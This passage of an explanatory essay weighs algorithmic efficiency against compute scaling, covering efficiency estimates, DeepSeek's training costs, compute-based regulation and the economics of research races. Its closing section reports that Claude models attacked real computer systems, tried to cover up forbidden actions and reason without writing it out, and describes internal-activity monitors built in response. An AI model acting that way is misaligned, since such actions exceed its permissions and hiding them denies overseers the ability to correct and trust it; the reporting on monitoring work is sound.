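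The Gundlach team trained all its models on the same collection of web text, so its experiments don't measure the effect of better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data is the main source of what people call algorithmic progress. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of artificial mathematics and code meant to raise its benchmark scores, while Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that, so Qwen3 looks more efficient.

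The efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured, 12 times from data and 3.7 times from model design, support this. Here too, though, the combined gain was less than the product of the two, which is 44 times. Data and model design together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year from 2019 to 2025, or about 15 times in total.

Better data may help small developers more than any other kind of progress. A small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering matters a great deal. Patel and Han suggest that a large model may do better with much more text of lower average quality. Forethought describes research that went further, concluding that developers with enough compute should not filter at all. If so, some data improvements help less as scale grows, unlike the Transformer, which helps more, and a company that stayed small would have kept more of the benefit from those data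 improvements.

It is less clear how much reinforcement learning depends on scale. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI estimates the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. Forethought thinks the method probably works better at larger scale, because developers can reward a model only when it succeeds. A small model that solves a type of problem once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward to learn from, whereas a larger model that solves one in ten can learn quickly. Small models also stop improving at a lower level. But nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, which Gundlach's team did measure for the Transformer.

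### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's newer estimate uses benchmark scores, so it captures some of the progress from data and later training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

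where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in each generation had the same training recipe, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. This largely avoids the problem that Whitfill identified.

The average value of k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

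e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimated gain depends heavily on k. It is 5 times a year based on the first Llama generation, 4 times based on the second, and 20 times based on Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods help equally at every scale. They say they didn't have enough data to test this assumption, which the Gundlach experiments contradict.

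Some estimates instead track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Using this method, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. The method can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million.

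The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved about every 8 months, but at 88% accuracy it appeared to halve every 3 weeks.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data at a small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
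| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's pretraining loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark performance at the frontier | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, February 2026 | 10 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

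The third figure is the yearly average of a 700-fold gain over seven years. The estimates are lowest for controlled experiments and highest when they use benchmarks and include gains from new data and later stages of training. This pattern could mean that much of the recent progress came from data and reinforcement learning, or that developers have become better at training for benchmarks.

Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold each year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He is uneasy about this estimate because it implies a roughly million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and don't have very different designs. Scale-dependence and better data each explain part of that gain, but he isn't sure they explain all of it. He also notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth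 in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

These estimates rely on models released before 2026 or on small experiments, so they can't show whether better methods caused the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss this year.

### Were scale and algorithms alternatives?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, although training the two models took about the same amount of compute. Someone who wanted only a model as good as GPT-3 could therefore have waited and trained one with far fewer chips.

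The Gundlach team's lines also show that better methods can outweigh a large advantage in compute. Suppose one developer has the methods of 2012 and 1.3 × 10^22 operations, while another has the methods of 2023 and a hundredth of the compute. At the second developer's scale, the newer methods are worth roughly 600 times as much compute, which more than makes up for the gap. At the first developer's scale, they would be worth 3,360 times as much. Because the newer methods help more at larger scale, having good algorithms gives a company that wants the best possible model a reason to buy more chips.

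The growth in compute may also have partly caused the pattern, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Experiments on existing methods can't rule this out, because those methods were developed while the field was growing.

OpenAI already had the Transformer in 2018, so its choice was also different from the choice between an LSTM and a Transformer. The later changes to model design that Gundlach's team tested have added little at small scale, and better data has probably added more. A company that put algorithms first could have counted on gradual improvements like these, but it would have needed another discovery as important as the Transformer to replace the thousands-fold growth in compute that followed. The Transformer is the only discovery of that importance in the record since 2012.

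## Could developers have put efficiency first?

If OpenAI had decided in 2018 to spend its money on finding better methods, and to build bigger models only when it ran out of ideas, an assistant like ChatGPT would probably have arrived later but might have needed far fewer chips. No leading company did this. The nearest thing to a test is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer and has had to work around American restrictions on chip exports.

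There are good reasons to think that companies could have used compute more efficiently. Some models use it about 40 times as efficiently as others from the same developer and period. People also learn from far fewer words than models do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepSeek's V3 model trained on more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison shows that much more efficient learning is possible, although children also see and touch things, evolution has shaped their brains, and nobody knows how to build a machine that learns the way they do.

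A company that can't buy more chips has to look for such savings, but one with plenty of money has little reason to spend two years looking when it can improve its models sooner by buying chips.

### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap to train

V3 came out in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways in which the company saved compute, time or memory:

- **Using part of the network.** V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a router picks 8 out of 256 small networks, called experts. Each token therefore takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would take if V3 used every parameter.
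- **Balancing the experts.** If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead makes the router slightly less likely to pick an overloaded expert after each step, and slightly more likely to pick an underused one.
- **Shorter numbers.** V3 does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory.
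- **Hiding delays.** DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips could exchange data while they were calculating.
- **Compressing the model's memory.** A Transformer stores information about every earlier token so that it can refer back to it. V3 stores a compressed version, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

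DeepSeek then used V3 as the basis for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, developers train a second network to estimate how well the model will do, and reward the model for doing better than that. DeepSeek left out the second network and instead had the model answer each question several times, then compared each answer's score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the four above the average and less likely to produce answers like the twelve below it.

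DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000. The cost was low partly because V3 was already a strong model, and partly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so even small budgets still brought large gains.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The estimate became famous as evidence that American companies were wasting money.

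| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments. The table covers only V3's training, so it also leaves out the training of the company's R1 model that V3 partly learned to reason from.

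*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented American model, gives an idea of how much such totals can leave out. The model's developers tried four values for one setting in one later stage of training, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's later training.

DeepSeek still saved a lot of computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or slightly lower quality that took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference. The rest of DeepSeek's engineering helped its chips do roughly as much arithmetic an hour as Meta's,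 despite their slower connections.

V3 also fits the usual scaling formulas. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used them to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this design, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

### What Hao and Amodei made of it

Hao thinks DeepSeek disproved the claim that scaling was the only way to make AI more capable. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says Chinese companies matched American ones with "two orders of magnitude" less computing power, and with less energy and data. She adds that DeepSeek mostly combined techniques other researchers had already published.

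A hundredfold saving is too high an estimate for models of similar quality. V3 used about an eleventh of Llama's compute and about a sixth of GPT-4's, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. It also trained on nearly as much text as Llama. Hao's case is strongest when the comparison is with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a month after R1. GPT-4.5 probably took at least dozens of times as much training compute as V3, yet R1 did far better on competition mathematics, scoring about 80% against 37% on one well-known test. R1 did better because it was trained to reason, a method OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier with o1. GPT-4.5 knew more, but the new method improved mathematical performance more than a huge increase in scale did.

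Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was impressive but roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out 9 to 12 months after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he thought it was weaker by enough to halve the expected cost again. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, which would put DeepSeek slightly behind the trend.

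Amodei also argued that DeepSeek wasn't especially short of chips. According to unconfirmed reports, it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. He guessed this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had. On this view, DeepSeek's total spending wasn't very different from theirs, and export controls weren't the main reason for its inventions.

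*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying the opposite about chips. He said that money had "never been the problem" but that bans on advanced chips were. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down both DeepSeek's achievement and its difficulties. Still, his main point about cost doesn't depend on his motives, because DeepSeek itself says the $5.6 million excludes research. V3's design also gives some support to the chief executive's view, because engineers with better-connected chips would have had less need to hide the delays between them.

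If Amodei is right about the trend, it gives Hao's argument considerable support. If costs fall fourfold every year, a patient developer could have built each generation of models for a fraction of what the leaders paid. But it would always have been behind the leaders, and it would have relied on others to find many of the savings.

### Has DeepSeek kept up?

DeepSeek's later models are a better test than V3, which could have been a one-time success. In April 2026, DeepSeek released two versions of V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller one, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters for each token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its pretraining took about three-quarters of V3's compute. After pretraining alone, it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

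DeepSeek also built a larger version, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training it took about three times V3's compute. So even the company best known for efficiency used its better methods to build a bigger model as well as a cheaper one.

DeepSeek said V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the gap at about eight months. CAISI (2026) found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 in its tests, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made it look comparable to models released only two months earlier. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 were close on public tests. For example, V4-Pro solved 74% of one set of real programming problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

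V4-Pro was cheap for its ability, but not dramatically so. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

In September, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), it has about a third of V4-Pro's total parameters and costs about a quarter as much per token, but scored higher on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charges $0.60 to $1.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charges $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that difference may be profit, so the prices don't show how much cheaper V4.1 Flash is to run.

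Other efficient followers have stayed about as close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

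Amodei predicted in January 2025 that several companies would be able to make good reasoning models only briefly, as spending on reinforcement learning rose. Nearly two years later, several companies still can. But these companies don't show what would have happened if everybody had put efficiency first, because they could see which of the leaders' ideas had worked and may also have learned from the leaders' models. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei mentioned reports that DeepSeek had trained on an OpenAI model's answers, though he hadn't examined the evidence.

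### How much compute a new idea needs

Pachocki thinks that a company with fewer chips would also find fewer good methods, and OpenAI's use of its chips partly supports this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as other estimates suggest, the other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments and unreleased models.

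That doesn't show how much of the experimenting was necessary. A company with thousands of spare chips will run experiments that a poorer one would skip. Many of OpenAI's experiments presumably tested whether an idea worked at large scale, which matters less to a developer that doesn't plan to build large models.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and worked out how much compute the published experiments behind each one had used. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A modern chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second could repeat them in about 28 hours.

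A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check that the results matched. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100s. Researchers with only eight H100s could have developed about half of all the innovations. About half also needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

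This is the best evidence that a developer could have made a lot of progress on algorithms with few chips. Barnett thinks his figures might understate what was possible, since researchers who were short of compute would have used it more carefully.

However, he counted only the experiments that researchers reported. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, finding a good idea could take ten times as much compute as the published figure. He also left out follow-up work to check that a method still helps in large models, and anything that companies keep secret. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but a 28-hour experiment could not have shown that its advantage would keep growing with scale.

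New ideas are also becoming more expensive to develop. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is out of reach for most universities, but companies used 10 to 100 times as many to train frontier models in 2025. An efficiency-first laboratory would therefore have needed a substantial supply of chips, but not one on the scale of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025.

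### When a small budget is enough

Whether such a laboratory could eventually catch up depends on what people want from AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, as long as it benefits from better chips and methods. But the leader can stay ahead forever on a measure that has no maximum.

Suppose two developers start with equally good models. Better chips and methods make each dollar of compute four times as effective every year. One developer keeps its budget fixed, while the other also quadruples its budget each year, so its effective compute grows 16-fold. If loss above the floor falls with compute as the Chinchilla formula predicts, and both start at 1, they progress like this:

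| Years | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8.5 |

The ratio between the two developers' losses above the floor keeps growing, even though the difference shrinks towards zero after about three years of growth and the smaller developer is catching up by that measure. If loss above the floor is proportional to the chance of a mistake at each step of a task, then after ten years the smaller developer's model makes mistakes 8.5 times as often, and the richer developer's model can reliably do tasks about 8.5 times as long.

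Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the user. Someone who needs a speech recogniser that makes almost no errors will see little difference between the two models. Similarly, hardly anyone needs a stronger chess program, because a cheap phone can already beat the world champion. But a company that wants an AI to work alone on a month-long research project will pay for the better model.

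The same distinction affects how one reads the benchmarks. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 15% below at the start of the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, which means that DeepSeek's lost 14% more points.

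This is fairly good news for the tools Hao wants in medicine and education, many of which only need to perform well enough for their purpose. But efficient followers are unlikely to make the leaders stop scaling, because part of the market will always want the best model.

### Would efficiency save electricity?

The rebound effect is the tendency to use more of something once it becomes cheaper to use. If a new method halves the electricity a model needs per answer, and people ask for 50% more answers, total use falls by only a quarter. If they ask for three times as many answers, total use rises by half. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the second outcome in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's coal consumption.

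Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied this idea to AI in 2025. They argued that more efficient models and chips wouldn't necessarily reduce AI's environmental harm, because the savings could lead to more use. They said researchers had to study both the technology and how companies and customers respond.

Amodei says that companies put what they save through more efficient training into smarter models, and usually spend more than before, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. In the months after R1, OpenAI was still looking for places to build. Hao says an employee told her, "We're running out of land and power", and that the company was making deals for data centres in the Middle East.

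DeepSeek also expects people to use the computation it saves. When V4-Pro works with a million tokens of text, it needs only 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as V3.2 did. The V4 report presents this as a way to make longer tasks and longer reasoning practical. If users then have the model write four times as many tokens, it will do slightly more arithmetic than before.

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. In 2025 it expected their use to more than double by 2030. AI became much more efficient while its use of electricity grew, but this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Demand for AI would have risen anyway as models improved, and without better methods each answer would have used more electricity.

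So efficiency alone probably wouldn't have produced the savings Hao hopes for, at least while companies were racing. It would work much better with a limit on electricity or chips. If a government allowed a company only 100 megawatts, a more efficient method would let the company serve more people but couldn't push its power use above that limit. Efficiency would also help with some local problems that Hao describes, such as the 35 or so gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. A company that needs fewer chips in one place has less reason to install its own turbines there.

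### Would it be safer?

Efficient models would be harder to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, which makes compute useful for governments to monitor. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on the compute that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. He thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

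Better algorithms gradually weaken any such limit. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, and the law requires safety checks above 10^25. Developers could train an equally dangerous model below the threshold after about two years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or after one year if they become ten times as efficient.

V4-Pro is already close to this situation. The European Union's AI Act has rules meant for the world's most powerful models, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the usual formula, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, although CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5. Its later training may have taken it over the threshold, and the European Commission can also designate a model for other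 reasons.

Many dangerous abilities also only need to reach a certain level to cause a disaster. An AI that can reliably guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, for example, doesn't need to get any better at it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that developers with small budgets would eventually reach such levels too, so restrictions on chips could delay the spread of these abilities but not prevent it.

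For this reason, some people who want to halt AI development would also restrict research on algorithms. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He concludes from his study that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In November 2025, he and his colleagues published a draft international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods.

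Such a ban would be far harder to enforce than a limit on data centres. If eight chips are enough for half of the important innovations, as Barnett's figures suggest, inspectors would have to watch thousands of small laboratories. The ban would also cover much of what Hao wants developers to do. She and the institute both oppose the race, but she sees efficient algorithms as the way out of it, while the institute sees them as part of the danger.

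The best reply on Hao's side is that if only companies with millions of chips can build good models, a handful of executives will decide who may use them and for what. Cheaper methods would let universities, small countries and public bodies build their own. Mozilla gives the example of Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and training code. If several hundred organisations could build a good model, being first would also be worth less, which should make companies less desperate to win.

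Whether that would make the world safer depends partly on the balance of power between attackers and defenders. More developers means a greater chance of catastrophe if a single badly aligned model is enough to cause one, but having many models may be safer if the well-behaved ones can together contain a bad one.

It also depends on whether the leaders can keep their lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might be able to spend six months of that lead on making its models safe. Efficient followers make such a lead hard to keep. By most estimates, the best Chinese models in 2026 have been three to eight months behind, so spending six months on safety would use up most or all of the lead.

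In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, halving what a team loses by coming second can double the leader's level of safety, but halving the leader's lead cancels the gain. Spreading efficient methods therefore makes this kind of race safer only if it reduces that loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

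## Has the race narrowed exploratory research?

Better algorithms come from people trying ideas that might fail. Hao thinks the race has pushed out this kind of work. If she is right, the race has also slowed the search for the efficient methods she would prefer. Economists have studied whether competition makes researchers less adventurous since at least the 1980s, and most but not all of their models support her view.

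### Why competitors choose similar projects

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Dasgupta and Maskin modelled two teams working on the same problem. Society benefits only from the better result, whichever team produces it, but each team cares a great deal about winning because the winner gets the whole reward.

Suppose two teams are trying to solve the same problem and will split a prize if both succeed. A familiar approach has a 50% chance of working, and will work either for both teams or for neither. An unusual approach has a 30% chance, whether or not the familiar one works. If both teams use the familiar approach, there is a 50% chance that at least one solves the problem. If one team switches to the unusual approach, that chance rises to 65%. But neither team has a reason to switch, because switching would cut its own expected share of the prize from 25% to 22.5%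 and raise its rival's from 25% to 42.5%.

Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded that competing researchers choose projects that are too similar. They also found that competition can make research too risky. In one of their examples, a team expects a result of quality between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose a project with the same range or one with a range of 3 to 6. Both projects average 4.5. But a team earns nothing when it loses, so a very bad result is no worse for it than a slightly bad one. By their formula, choosing the riskier project raises the rival's expected reward from 2.33 to 2.61 and lowers the first team's from 2.33 to 2.28.

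A race can lead every competitor to make the same enormous bet rather than favour cautious research. Several companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on similar models, which fits this pattern.

Under different assumptions, *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Theory alone therefore can't show that racing has narrowed AI research.

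### How a quick project beats a better one

*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) studies a bias that fits Hao's argument more closely. In its model, firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries.

Suppose two laboratories can each choose between a quick project, which takes one year and is worth $60 million, and a slow one, which takes three years and is worth $100 million. A laboratory without a rival would choose the slow project. With a rival, the first to finish gets most of the customers. If both choose the same project, each has an even chance of winning everything. If they choose differently, the quick laboratory earns $60 million and the slow one earns $20 million. The table shows what a laboratory can expect to earn.

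| | Rival chooses quick | Rival chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chooses quick | $30 million | $60 million |
| Laboratory chooses slow | $20 million | $50 million |

The quick project pays better whatever the rival does, so both choose it and expect $30 million each. They would expect $50 million each if both chose the slow one.

Suppose instead that a laboratory that arrives late with the better product can still earn $40 million. If one laboratory chooses the quick project, the other does better by choosing the slow one, and customers eventually get both products. As with safety, the damage depends on how much the laboratory that finishes second can still earn. AI companies that fell behind have often won customers back, so this second version may be closer to the truth for many products. But executives will act as if the first version is true if they expect the company that builds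 AGI first to take everything.

When a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter it, and the competition pushes them towards quicker but less promising projects. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, estimated the size of this effect in drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic. They calculated that a planner trying to do the most good would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. These figures depend on their model of what the planner would choose, but the pandemic resembles the AI boom in that the rewards grew very suddenly.

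Researchers can also crowd into popular fields without rushing. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives an example with two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem each period, and two working on it together have a 1/2 chance, so the second adds only 1/8. Over two periods, their expected total is 2.55 if they start on different problems and 2.50 if they both start on the valuable one. But the researcher who starts on the minor problem expects to earn 0.90, compared with 1.25 from joining the other researcher, so both start on the valuable one.

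The loss in this example is only about 2%. When there are many fields and researchers never switch between them, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could produce up to about 20% more value than competition does. They think the loss can be far larger when researchers move from problem to problem, because competitors solve the best problems too soon and leave poorer ones for later.

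Their model has a fixed number of researchers, though, and the AI boom has attracted many new ones. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 and the share working on unusual ideas falls from 30% to 10%, the number working on those ideas still more than triples.

### Is AI research becoming less varied?

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos measured the range of topics in AI papers posted online and found that their diversity had stopped growing in the preceding years. Papers involving companies were less varied than purely academic ones but received more citations. Company researchers also concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

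The study came out two years before ChatGPT, when few companies were trying to build AGI. So the narrowing had started before most of the companies Hao criticises joined the race. The study's main concern was large technology companies, which had reasons to favour methods that use a lot of data and chips whether or not they cared about AGI.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it measured how much the technical terms in pairs of papers from the same discipline overlapped. In mathematics and physics, the average overlap hardly changed. In computer science, it rose almost in a straight line for the whole decade, as researchers concentrated on deep learning and then generative AI.

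The decline seems to have slowed slightly since 2021. If the AGI race were the main cause, we would expect the decline to have steepened after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This is good evidence that much of the concentration would have happened without the race, since researchers naturally move towards methods that work.

The study is weaker evidence about AI research itself because it covers all of computer science. If the share of papers about AI rises from 20% to 50%, the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 25%. Papers would then look more alike on average even if AI research were as varied as ever. Stock phrases can also make papers look more alike. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, about matters such as licensing and authors' roles, from biomedical papers, most of the apparent convergence disappeared.

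Industry's growing role is easier to document. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. It also compares the US government's $1.5 billion in funding for non-defence academic AI research with a similar sum that Google spent on DeepMind alone. But the 90% figure counts only finished models, so it leaves out good ideas from universities that didn't build a notable model.

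Companies have also become more secretive, which makes their research harder to measure. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The company said its teams could still publish. Secrecy leads rivals to repeat each other's failed experiments. However, it also gives companies a reason to look for unusual discoveries, because they can profit from them for longer.

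### What researchers said when they left

Several well-known scientists have left large companies to work on other approaches. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, left at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs. He thinks language models will not lead to humanlike intelligence, and he wants to build "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. In January 2026, he told the Financial Times that his colleagues had offered Meta plenty of new ideas, but the company chose things that were "essentially safe and proved". He linked this to pressure from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to develop products faster.

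LeCun's account is close to Hao's, but he had also lost an argument at Meta, which reorganised its AI work in 2025 around people who believed in language models more than he did. A company isn't necessarily being hasty when it drops a research programme it expects to fail.

Jerry Tworek is harder to dismiss as an outsider to the winning approach, because he helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models. When he left in January 2026, he wrote that he wanted to explore research that was "hard to do at OpenAI". Soon afterwards, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

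Chen and Tworek could both be right, because a company can support hundreds of small projects and still refuse to give a tenth of its chips to one unusual idea. OpenAI does seem to spend most of its research compute on experiments and unreleased models, but that doesn't show how unusual the experiments are.

Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in 2023 and co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. At the time he blamed bureaucracy, which can develop at any large company, even without a race. By October 2025 his argument was closer to Hao's. He told a conference in San Francisco that he was "absolutely sick" of Transformers, and that the flood of money and talent into AI had somehow narrowed the research. He said the Transformer had come out of informal conversations among colleagues who were free to follow their interests.

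David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human writing. He has talked mainly about what he wants to build, not about anything Google stopped him from doing, so his departure is weak evidence about conditions there.

All four now run or help run companies that raise money by promising something the big laboratories don't offer, so they have an obvious reason to describe their old employers as stuck. The best evidence would come from the researchers who stayed and had their proposals rejected, but they rarely speak publicly.

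### Interpretability researchers change course

Safety research has changed direction too. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly sought a complete explanation of how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

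Much of the reason is urgency. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

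The original aim had also proved difficult, whereas researchers have made good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also still does basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

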